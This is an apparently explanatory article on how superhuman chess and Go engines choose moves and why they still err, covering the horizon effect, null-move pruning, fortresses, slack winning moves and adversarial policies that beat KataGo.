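# Characteristic errors of superhuman game-playing engines

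## How engines choose moves and what counts as an error

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. The chess programs of the 1950s lost to beginners. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go. The best engines are now superhuman, meaning they beat the best human players over a series of normal games. Stockfish is a free chess engine whose developers rate version 18 (2026) above any human, even on old or cheap hardware. On the fastest machines it searches more than 500 million positions a second.

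Superhuman engines play no better than people in some positions. They still make mistakes, and some of these look absurd to ordinary players. The kinds of mistakes an engine makes depend a good deal on how it chooses moves, and engines use two main methods.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Most chess engines use the older method, minimax search. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The engine gives every resulting position an evaluation, which is a numerical estimate of how good the position is, made without searching further. Evaluations are usually measured in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the value of each White move is the lowest evaluation among the positions those replies lead to. White plays the move with the highest value.

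| White's move | Evaluations after Black's three replies | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +2, +5 | +2 |
| B | −1, skipped, skipped | −1 at most |
| C | +6, +1, skipped | +1 at most |

The best-looking position in the table is the +6 behind C, but Black has no reason to allow it. White plays A.

The engine skips some entries because it uses alpha-beta pruning. A guarantees White +2. The first reply to B gives −1, and Black's other replies could only lower B's value, so the engine skips them. C could still be better than A after its first reply is evaluated, but not after its second, so the engine skips the third. It evaluates six of the nine positions and gets the same result as it would from evaluating all nine.

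The savings multiply in a deeper tree. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) ran Stockfish at a fixed depth of five single moves and counted an average of 338 positions per search. With about thirty legal moves a turn, the full tree would hold more than 24 million positions. Alpha-beta accounts for only part of that gap. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to skip or shorten lines, and these, unlike alpha-beta, can throw out a good move.

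The other weak point is the evaluation. In Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish, people wrote the evaluation by hand, so their own understanding of chess limited how good it could be, as Hamara and colleagues point out. Stockfish now uses a small neural network for the evaluation but keeps the alpha-beta search. Either way, minimax passes an error at the bottom of the tree up to the top. If the position marked +2 contains a forced loss two moves further on, the engine still plays A. This is the horizon effect, an error caused by a bad outcome lying just beyond the depth of the search.

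### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has far more legal moves than chess, 361 on the first turn alone, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand. Modern Go engines use neural networks to narrow the search. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created the leading open-source Go engine, KataGo, describes a network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value output estimates each side's chance of winning. AlphaGo used a separate network for each output, while KataGo uses one network with two "heads", but the outputs serve the same purposes.

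The search then grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, choosing one at every turn, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. Each step is called a visit, and the number of visits measures how long the engine searches.

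Everything depends on how the walk chooses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the rule that engines of this family share. At each turn the walk takes the move m with the highest score, where

score(m) = V(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

V(m) is the average value found so far below move m, P(m) is the move's policy probability, n(m) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits for all moves in that position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the bonus from the value and follows the move with the lowest score.

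Take c = 1 and a position in which the search has spent 100 visits.

| Move | V | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.600 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.399 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The search visits B next because B has had fewer visits than A and so gets a larger bonus, which outweighs its lower average. As B gets more visits, its bonus shrinks, and the search returns to A unless B's average rises. When time runs out, the engine generally plays the move with the most visits.

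Move C has no visits and therefore no average, so KataGo gives it the average of the position above it, minus a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the policy's probability. In this example, the result is 0.35. For C to catch up with A, its bonus has to reach about 0.20, which requires √N = 200, or about 40,000 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. An engine using that many visits in this example would never search C, and would miss it even if C were the winning move.

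Real engines have refinements that the example leaves out, but KataGo's developers know the problem well. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an experimental feature from October 2025 for when a user steps forward through a variation until the engine finds a good move that had been a "blind spot". The program stores what it found, so when the user steps back, the search from the earlier position is far more likely to find the move too.

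### Self-play

The networks learn through self-play, in which the engine plays many games against itself and searches at every move. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the policy output to match the search's choices and the value output to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next round of searching stronger, and the cycle repeats. By mid-2026, KataGo's public training run, which began in November 2020, had collected more than 95 million self-play games.

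The network learns its two outputs at different speeds. Each game provides a couple of hundred examples of move choices but only one final result, so in the plain version of the method the estimate of the winner improves slowly and noisily, as Wu explains in the podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted. KataGo rebalances its training data to compensate. Rebalancing doesn't help with positions that almost never come up in self-play, because there the network has to extrapolate from more ordinary ones.

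### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group of stones encloses. A group with two separate eyes can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both and can only play one stone at a time. A false eye looks like an eye, but some of the stones around it depend on that point for their connection to the group, so the opponent can threaten them and force the owner to fill it.

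A ko is a position in Go where the players could keep capturing a single stone from each other indefinitely. The rules forbid retaking immediately, so a player who wants to retake must first play elsewhere, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. A player's score is the territory they surround plus, depending on the rules, either their stones on the board or the prisoners they took. People normally agree on which stones could not avoid capture and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, players make no such agreement, and every stone still on the board counts except a few that are provably doomed. White receives komi, extra points (6.5 in those experiments) to make up for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. Between unequal players,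 the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board.

### Two meanings of "error"

Every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move if both sides play the best moves. No move can improve that result for the player who makes it, and perfect play never worsens it. A move is an error against perfect play if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

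Test results show that even the best chess engines make errors. Developers test engines in game pairs, two games from the same opening with the colours swapped. An engine that played both games perfectly could not lose the pair, because any disadvantage the opening gave it in one game would fall to its opponent in the other. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many game pairs against Stockfish 18 as it lost. Stockfish 18, which no human can beat, therefore made at least one error in every pair it lost, and so did Stockfish 19 in the pairs it lost.

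A practical error is a move that lowers the player's actual chance of winning, given who the opponent is and how much time is left. Often a move is an error in both senses, but it can be an error in only one. In a drawn chess position, for example, a safe move might lead to a certain draw, while another move sets a trap that loses to one precise defence and wins against anything else. If the opponent finds the defence one time in five, the trap scores 0.8 points a game on average and the safe move 0.5. The trap is therefore the better choice against this opponent, although it is an error against perfect play and would score nothing against an engine that always finds the defence.

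The reverse happened in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the handicap at a lead of about 17 points. Nobody has proved that such a lead wins, but it is hard to doubt. If it does, KataGo began each game in a lost position, and until Shin slipped, none of its moves could count as an error against perfect play, because every move still lost. Its moves could still differ enormously in how difficult they made the game for Shin, and they made the first game difficult enough that Shin lost it badly.

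Shin won the next two games and the match, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The same report gives Shin's chance of winning at the start of the last game as 99%, which looks like an engine's estimate. The value network learns to predict the results of self-play, so 99% is roughly Shin's chance of winning if KataGo took over both sides. Before the match, most observers thought one win out of three would be a good result for Shin.

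The match does not show that KataGo is weaker than the best humans, because Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. There is little doubt that KataGo is stronger on even terms. ELF OpenGo, an older engine, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top thirty professionals, and KataGo overtook it with a small fraction of the training it has had since. KataGo's strongest rated network in mid-2026 dated from April of that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project has since released networks built on the transformer, the design behind large language models. KataGo's published ratings come from games between its own networks, and the project warns that this may inflate them slightly. The ratings are also averages over ordinary games, so they can hide a very bad result in an unusual position.

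Errors against perfect play don't depend on the opponent, but finding them requires an exact solution, which exists only for small games and for chess endings with few pieces. An engine's percentage can't replace that solution because, as Wu points out in the Go Magic article, a solved position would show a definite result, whereas an evaluation of 70% means the system hasn't determined one. For everything else, researchers use a stronger engine to estimate how much value a move lost. In chess, they often use the average loss in hundredths of a pawn. Any mistakes in the stronger engine's evaluations affect the error count.

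### Visible and hidden errors

Whether people notice an error is separate from how much it harms the engine's position. A visible error is one that a competent person can recognise from the position when the engine makes it, such as leaving a queen where a pawn can take it or abandoning a large group with one liberty left. Other errors are recognised only afterwards, as when a position collapses fifteen moves after a quiet move that nobody questioned, and analysts trace the collapse back to that move. A hidden error is one that people do not recognise without a stronger engine or an exact solution, even when they know how the game ended.

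People make hidden errors too. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then a world chess champion, resigned a game against the engine Deep Fritz because he believed his position was lost. Later analysis suggested it was a draw.

People may believe an engine plays almost perfectly only because they have had no way to check. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives the example of awari, an African board game in which two players sow seeds around two rows of pits. The two best programs were thought to play almost perfectly until the researchers Romein and Bal compared them with a complete solution of the game. One had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and the other 87%.

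When a game has not been solved, researchers have to rely on more computation to check an engine's verdicts. Wu's project publishes opening books for Go on a 9 by 9 board, which are large collections of positions that KataGo has analysed in depth. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines judged drawn in the 2024 edition held up under further analysis, but that the verdicts on some others changed greatly. Those wrong verdicts had been available to players for two years, and the 2026 edition presumably contains some as well.

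So whether a mistake is hidden depends on who is looking at it and what tools they have. It also depends on how much they defer to the engine. 羊城晚报 observed of the Shin match that when an engine starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. It usually does, so a player who has learned this may see a plain blunder and look for a deep idea behind it.

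### The word "adversarial"

Research on adversarial policies uncovered several of the best-known engine errors. An adversarial policy is a player trained only to exploit one particular opponent. In the Go studies, this player is the adversary and KataGo is the victim. Wang and colleagues let their adversary run KataGo's network on any position, but not read the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass. The adversary beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, so it was winning by exploiting a flaw in KataGo rather than by being good at Go.

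In AI safety, the same word often describes an AI system that works against the people in charge of it, for instance by concealing what it is doing. KataGo is fallible, but it does nothing like that in these games. Its network is hard to interpret, so people may not be able to tell why it prefers a move, but anyone can read its evaluation and its expected line of play. In the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the decisive capture. It was choosing its moves using this badly wrong estimate.

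## Bad outcomes pushed beyond the search depth

In the mild form of the horizon effect, an engine plays into a loss that its search didn't reach. In the notorious form, the search finds the loss but also finds moves that delay it beyond the search depth, so the engine gives up material for the delay and suffers the loss anyway.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He worked through the examples in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and wrote that for a program of this kind, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

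### A doomed bishop

Berliner's main example has a black pawn attacking a white bishop on a4 (column a, row 4). The bishop's only safe retreat is b3, where Black can trap it by pushing another pawn to c4. A human player sees immediately that the bishop is lost. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so White should end up about three pawns down. The sums below ignore the pawn that White could win in return for the bishop.

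The engine searches three plies, a ply being one move by one player. At the end of each line it plays out any captures before it counts the material. Two of the lines it examines on its first turn matter here:

- White retreats at once. The bishop goes to b3, Black pushes the pawn to c4, and White plays something else. Playing out the captures shows Black taking the bishop, so the line scores −3.
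- White gives up a pawn first, by pushing it to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop goes to b3. That makes three plies, and Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the line scores −1. (If Black takes the bishop instead of the pawn, White takes the knight and the material is level.)

Black's push to c4 is just as strong in the second line. But there it would be the fourth ply, and it isn't a capture, so the engine never examines it. Since −1 is a better score than −3, the engine gives up the pawn.

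On the next turn the search starts two plies later and again finds the loss of the bishop. This time White can take a black bishop with a rook. A knight takes the rook, and the white bishop reaches b3 on the third ply. The engine plays this exchange because it loses material worth two pawns, while the white bishop is worth three. After that, the engine has no moves left that delay the loss of the bishop.

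| White's turn | Predicted total if the bishop retreats now | Predicted total if White gives something up first | What White loses | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | a pawn | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | a rook for a bishop | −3 |
| 3 | −6 | no delay left | the bishop | −6 |

White ends up six pawns down instead of three.

An engine can do the same damage by giving up only pawns. In *Re: What is horizon effect?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt (2006) gives the arithmetic for a piece worth three pawns, such as a bishop. Giving up a pawn to "save" the piece appears to gain two pawns (3 − 1 = 2). Hyatt points out that the calculation is the same a move later, so the engine gives up another pawn. It has no reason to stop after three, because the pawns it has already lost are missing from every line it compares. If it gives up four pawns this way and then loses the bishop, it is seven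 pawns down.

Berliner had watched programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row, from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, collected cases from the home computers of 1983. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a position in which Black could win easily by letting a rook go. Many programs instead pushed four pawns, one after another, onto the diagonal between the rook and the bishop attacking it. The bishop took all four, and the game was a draw. In another position, several programs gave up six pawns, the last just after it had become a queen, to delay the promotion of a single enemy pawn. They started with an easy win and finished in a position where White could force mate in eleven moves.

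### Gains taken too early

Berliner called all this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, which other researchers had largely overlooked. In the positive effect, the engine takes a lesser version of a gain because the better version lies beyond its search depth.

In one of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn two steps from becoming a queen. If White pushes the pawn at once, Black has to give up a knight for it. A three-ply search chooses this push because it wins the knight within three plies, but White then has to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, which Black couldn't prevent, the pawn would be certain to become a queen. Berliner compared such a pawn to money in the bank, which a player shouldn't spend before looking at the different ways to spend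 it.

The engine can also make a gain appear where there is none. For example, White's evaluation rewards a knight on the central square e5, but Black can always chase it away with a pawn. A five-ply search finds a line in which White exchanges pawns and then rooks, which takes four plies, and puts the knight on e5 on the fifth. Black's pawn move would be the sixth ply, beyond the search, so White starts the exchanges to reach a square the knight can be forced to leave immediately.

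### Why the search picks these lines

The engine found the threat to the bishop and ended up six pawns down. A player who had missed the threat altogether would have retreated the bishop, lost it, and been three pawns down, so the engine's inability to see far enough does not fully explain the loss.

The engine pushes losses beyond its search depth because it compares thousands of lines and plays the one with the highest score. A line's score is its true value plus any error in the evaluation at its end, so a line can score highly because it is good or because it ends where the evaluation is wrong in the engine's favour. In a bad position there may be no good lines, so the engine plays one of the second kind. Hyatt therefore insists that the search "uses" its own limit to hide losses, rather than just being too shallow to find them, though nothing in the program intends this. Any procedure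 that picks the highest of many imperfect estimates has some tendency to pick overestimates. AlphaGo's forcing moves after move 87 of its fourth game against Lee Sedol look similar, although its search has no fixed depth.

Occasionally this error leads an engine to the right move. In 1983 Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers a composed problem in which White wins by sacrificing a knight. After about an hour and a half the machine switched to the sacrifice. It appeared to have found a checkmate eleven plies deep, which no home computer of the time could do. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, reports that a reader, Timm Deeg, moved a couple of the pieces and showed that the machine had chosen the sacrifice only because it pushed the promotion of a black pawn past the search horizon. When left running overnight, the computer went back to a losing move.

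### What the remedies leave uncovered

The oldest remedy, already at work in the bishop example, is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until the position is quiet, usually by examining only captures. Engines play very badly without it. A one-ply search will take a protected rook with its queen and count a gain of five pawns, because the recapture of the queen is on the second ply. But the standard version doesn't cover quiet threats, and the move that traps the bishop is one. Adding every quiet threat would turn quiescence search back into full search.

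Another early fix was to take the line the engine was about to play and search it two plies deeper. This catches the threat to the bishop but fails against threats that take two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could never be an adequate solution.

Programmers then began to extend the search selectively. Suppose a player's queen is trapped but the player can keep giving check. Each check and its forced reply use up two plies, so after enough checks the loss of the queen is beyond the search depth. A check extension searches one ply deeper for every check, so a check and its reply use up only one ply of the set depth. A recapture extension does the same for every recapture. Neither extension would have applied to White's pawn sacrifice, because the sacrifice isn't a check and Black's reply is a first capture, not a recapture.

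Singular extensions, which Deep Blue or its predecessors used, are more general. If one move is much better than all the others, the engine searches that move deeper. This helps most with long forced sequences, and much less with a slow threat that leaves several reasonable moves at each turn. All extensions also risk making the search tree endless. *Which nodes to search?* (1997), a set of UC Irvine lecture notes by David Eppstein, describes a way to avoid this by counting depth in twenty-fourths of a ply and never extending by a full ply.

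Modern engines look furthest ahead by searching a few lines very deeply and cutting most others short, but this risks discarding a strong sacrifice because it looks like a blunder.

The programmer H. G. Muller has suggested a blunter rule. When the search doesn't show whether a sacrifice has removed a threat or only delayed it, the engine should assume a delay. In *Horizon effect*, Muller concedes that the engine would then misjudge some sacrifices that do work, but thinks these errors would be rarer and more like human ones.

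Berliner believed that programs of the existing type could never play at master level. His own program, CAPS-II, used the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search and looked ten plies ahead, while the best programs managed five. It solved tactical problems well but played poor chess. Engines of the type he had dismissed eventually surpassed the masters, largely because computers became much faster. In his 1992 survey, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect of chess programs". By 2006 Hyatt thought the effect remained but was much less obvious because of the enormous search depths. In an analysis from January 2026, Stockfish completed a nominal depth of 85 plies and followed some lines to 131.

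### Skipping a turn

Null-move pruning, one of the shortcuts that make such depths possible, has a weakness of its own. It assumes that having the move is nearly always an advantage. To test a position, the engine lets the side to move skip its turn, which the rules forbid, and runs a shallower search. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine drops the position without a full search.

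The reasoning fails in zugzwang, where any move harms the player who makes it. Skipping a turn would help that player, so the test makes a bad position look good. Zugzwang is common in endings with few pieces, so engines usually switch off null-move pruning when a side has only its king and pawns, and some check the result with a second search.

In *Easy for humans, very hard for engines*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Corbit (2024) posted a position that this safeguard seems to miss. It comes from a composition by the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman. A black pawn attacks White's knight. White should ignore the threat and push a pawn to g3, which permanently shuts both black bishops in behind their own pawns. White's rook then confines the black king, and White's king comes in to help force mate. A rule that looks for positions with only kings and pawns doesn't apply here because Black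 has two bishops, even though neither can move.

Stockfish struggled badly with the position. Variants of Stockfish with less null-move pruning solved it quickly, and one of them, CorChess, found a forced mate after about 15 seconds. Those variants may differ from Stockfish in other ways, but another engine, Dragon, also solved it with null-move pruning switched off. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search and a large neural network, chose the right move immediately in all three tries.

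Michael Chaly objected in the thread that the position was "quite literally not chess". He argued that the engines that solve such positions easily do much worse in real games than the ones that don't. That's probably right, and it explains why the weakness lasts, since developers keep a shortcut that wins more games than it loses.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break in, however long it shuffles its pieces. People often recognise a fortress quickly because they can see that there is no way through. An engine that relies on search counts the extra material at the end of every line, and searching to any ordinary depth doesn't correct its evaluation, because the stronger side keeps its material but makes no progress.

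The fifty-move rule eventually contradicts the engine's evaluation. Under this rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, shows Stockfish scoring an obvious fortress as a win until that draw comes within its search depth. Even then, the engine can restart the count by moving a pawn.

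*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fast game between Stockfish and Leela in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew. At one point, after examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated itself as 7 pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above 3 for more than a hundred moves. An advantage of 3 normally means a winning chance of over 99%. The paper's largest network, without search, assigned 93% of its probability to the only move that draws and estimated the chance of a draw at 76%.

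Something similar happened in April 2025, when Leela gave up its queen to close the position. Stockfish had evaluated the position as a win for itself. It moved its pieces back and forth for dozens of moves, then sacrificed a rook to try to break through, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Grandmaster McShane (2025) writes in *Man and machine* that people can easily see what Stockfish couldn't.

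### The Penrose position

The best-known fortress is a composition that the mathematician Roger Penrose published in 2017. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the queen, rooks and king are stuck behind the pawns, and the bishops all move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares and not capturing either rook, since a capture would let Black's pieces out.

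The newly founded Penrose Institute presented the puzzle, which ordinary players could solve but an engine supposedly couldn't, as a way to study human insight. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the old engine Fritz 13 evaluated Black as 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini, searching 34 plies, gave Black a lead of 24.91. With two of the bishops removed, Fritz found the draw in seconds. The extra bishops make no difference to a person, but they give the search a vast number of pointless moves to try.

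How much this matters depends on whether a wrong evaluation leads to a wrong move. Friedel argues in ChessBase's article that engines would hold the draw with White while evaluating the position as lost, and Datta says the same in the newspaper column *CHESS#1244*. Friedel considers an older composition a fairer test. White has to sacrifice still more material to draw in that position, and an engine will choose the wrong plan and lose.

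DeepMind's experiments suggest that an engine could go wrong even in the Penrose position. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of the position on a version of AlphaZero, the self-taught successor to AlphaGo. Its policy output gave the same probability to drawing and losing king moves, and its search predicted a loss. It solved under 4% of a set of 53 fortresses and similar positions.

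Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero play training games from these positions, without giving it the solutions. It solved 96% of them, and 100% after they also adjusted the counter for the fifty-move rule. They stress that the positions are therefore not beyond computation. But what AlphaZero learned generalized only narrowly. It solved 88% of the remaining positions after training on a random part of the set, but only 12% when it was trained on one Penrose position and tested on another.

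### Current engines

Stockfish's developers long had little reason to fix this. As a commenter on the LessWrong post explains, they accept a change only if it passes many test games, and fortresses are so rare in those games that code to detect them added more complexity than strength. The two games above don't fit the post's claim that Leela does no better, though the claim may be true of the post's constructed example.

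Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations during the search when they keep turning out wrong. According to its release notes, this and other changes make it "significantly better" at evaluating fortresses. Its developers also train its evaluation network on positions scored by Leela, which may pass on some of Leela's judgement. They took this further in Stockfish 19, training on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network.

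In January 2026, Ajedrecista (2026) posted a position in *Fortress here?* from an online blitz game in which White had a rook and bishop against a queen and seemed to have a fortress. Stockfish's development version evaluated it as level, at −0.05, but only after searching 22 billion positions in 37 minutes. In shorter analysis it had put Black about a pawn ahead. Reckless, another of the strongest engines, gave Black an advantage of 3.54 after seven seconds. The search times differ too much to compare the two engines fairly, but quick analysis can clearly still mislead.

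An engine that judges fortresses better is not necessarily stronger overall. Leela's newer networks use the transformer design, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that they added over 100 points to Leela's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout cup run by the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). But Stockfish won TCEC's main event in April 2026, beating Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, 2026).

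### How people exploited these errors

People who knew how engines worked could exploit this. In 1983 Friedel played the CC Sensory 9, a popular home computer, and had only a king and a bishop left. The machine had dangerous pawns and a knight stuck in the corner, which Friedel's king could take at once. Taking it would have lost, because the machine's king would then have helped its pawns promote. Friedel instead moved the king one square away and left the knight under threat. The computer gave up a pawn to delay the capture, then another, and the game was a draw. If the king had been any nearer, the search would have found that the knight was lost whatever the machine played, and the machine would have ignored the knight and won.

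Tricks this crude did not work for long. Eppstein's 1997 notes already describe the horizon effect as something that "used to be" an easy way to beat computers.

Slower methods kept working for longer. Players kept the position closed and complicated, which shortened the engine's horizon, and built up advantages that would only matter twenty plies later. They also chose unusual openings so that the engine couldn't rely on its stored opening moves. These methods were never reliable. Kasparov tried unusual openings against Deep Blue in 1997, lost the match, and later wrote that they hadn't suited his own style either. Kramnik drew his 2002 match against Deep Fritz 4–4, resigning one game in a drawn position. As late as 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, a leading engine, in an online blitz game.

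In 2025 Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 in sixteen blitz games against a version of Leela that started every game without one of its knights.

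## Strange moves when the result seems settled

An engine that gives up pawns to delay a loss weakens its position. Engines also give up points and pieces without changing who wins, and spectators find these slack moves just as baffling. Most of them result from what the engine maximises. In the AlphaGo family, developers train the value network on wins and losses alone, so a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

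During the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo seemed to waste points. A Go fan explained that it would choose a move that wins by 1 point 90% of the time over one that wins by 10 points 80% of the time. Alex Irpan, who posted notes after each game, objected that this explanation still credited AlphaGo with too much. AlphaGo's objective didn't include the margin, so it compared only 90% with 80%, and points mattered only as far as they made a win more likely.

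Giving up points can make a win more likely. Say the engine leads by 8 points and one corner is unsettled. A defensive move gives up 3 points and makes the win certain, while fighting for the corner usually gains 4 points but loses 20 one time in ten. The engine defends, a choice Irpan calls "consolidation". *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, the release notes for KataGo 1.3, includes a warning that the engine may give up a point this way when it is far enough ahead. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, observes that experts in many games simplify when winning and complicate when losing, and that similar behaviour emerges in engines.

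People still tend to want a bigger lead than they need. Irpan gives a sensible reason: a player who counts a one-point lead may have miscounted by two. Engines can benefit from this cushion too, although Irpan thought they measured their own uncertainty exactly and could do without it. A winning percentage is itself an estimate, and KataGo put its chances above 99% in games it was about to lose to an adversary. A ten-point lead would survive an eight-point misjudgment of a corner, which could erase a one-point lead.

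### When every move looks the same

Many slack moves don't make the win any safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace them to the shape of the relationship between points and winning chances. Their Go engine, SAI, models it as an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

Here p is the chance of winning, L is the expected lead in points after komi, and β is larger when the score is more certain. The table assumes β = 0.5 and a move that loses two points.

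| Lead before | Lead after | Chance before | Chance after | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 18 | 99.995% | 99.988% | 0.008 |
| −20 | −22 | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.003 |

Morandin and colleagues compare the flat ends of the curve to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the slope that should guide learning becomes almost zero.

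If each estimate carries a random error of about 0.1 percentage points, an engine with a two-point lead would almost never mistake the wasteful move for a sound one, but with a 20-point lead it would pick the sound move only about 52% of the time. The real errors may well be smaller near 100%, but the network has very few losses from which to learn the difference, about one in 22,000 games at 99.995% and one in 8,000 at 99.988%.

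Searching longer doesn't help much. When all the moves have the same average value, only their exploration bonuses differ, so the search visits each move roughly in proportion to the probability the policy gives it. The engine therefore plays whatever move its policy already favoured. The policy learned its preferences from earlier searches with the same problem.

Engines also train less on decided positions. AlphaZero and Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, resigned hopeless games during self-play. Wu's 2019 version of KataGo played on, but it searched less once both sides' estimates of the loser's winning chances had stayed below 5% for five turns. It also gave those positions as little as a tenth of the normal weight in training.

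A later version of Morandin et al.'s *SAI* reports a blind test from July 2019 that suggests slack is not just weak endgame play. Leela Zero and a version of SAI that aimed for high scores each played 200 games on a 9 by 9 board against the same weaker network. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each engine without knowing which engine had played them. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI's average winning margin was 16.0 points and Leela Zero's was 6.3. Yet Leela Zero was the stronger engine, winning 359 of the 400 games they played against each other. The sample of 40 examined games is small, and the judges were amateurs.

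### Threats that anyone would answer

In a lost position, as the bottom row of the table shows, every move has a winning chance near zero, so the engine's choice is again close to arbitrary. But losing engines are also especially prone to making crude threats, because of averaging.

Suppose the engine can make a threat that has only one correct answer. The engine's winning chance is 1% after that answer and 90% after any other reply. If the search spends 95 of its first 100 visits on the correct answer and 5 on the others, the threat's average value is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 5.5%. A quiet move with a true winning chance of 2% looks worse, so the engine makes the threat. With more visits, the wrong replies take up a smaller share of the average, but the threat scores higher than the quiet move until that share falls to about 1.1%. Once the opponent has answered correctly, the engine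 can make the same mistake with another threat and lose a little more each time.

Even a search without this distortion may find that every quiet move loses. The engine is in effect searching against a copy of itself, which won't make the small mistakes that a patient human player waits for. The only wins left then depend on replies that no competent opponent would choose. Irpan saw this in a test program for noughts and crosses. When its opponent could complete either of two lines, the program blocked neither and made two in a row somewhere else. Blocking one line would still have lost, whereas its own pair would win if the opponent missed both. Irpan thought this was the most likely explanation of AlphaGo's strange moves after move 87 of its fourth game against Lee.

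Some of this risk-taking makes sense, because a player who only cares about winning should be willing to lose by more points if that improves their chances. According to KataGo's notes to version 1.3, an extra stone for Black at the start should be worth about 14 points, but in self-play KataGo predicted that Black would win by about 20. White, starting behind, gave up the other six points on average by taking risks to turn the game around.

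Threats also have drawbacks, though. In Go, a player who makes a threat early can't use it later in a ko fight, and a bad exchange may strengthen the opponent's stones. Against a weaker opponent, it can be better to keep the position solid and wait. Morandin et al. tested this by giving a much weaker network a two-stone handicap, partly offset by bonus points for SAI. In the hardest version they describe, two of the three strong SAI networks won less than 5% of their games. When the researchers deliberately distorted the networks' evaluations so that the position looked closer than it was, one of these two won 12% and the other 22.5%. The third network, which had done better to begin with, didn't improve, and at lighter handicaps the results were inconsistent.

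### Won games that go on and on

Chess has no points margin, so a winning engine wastes time and pieces rather than points. Under the rules, a fast win earns no more than a slow one. A post in the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* argues that Leela Chess Zero would learn to checkmate sooner if a win in 100 moves earned 1 point, one in 90 moves 1.1 and one in 80 moves 1.2.

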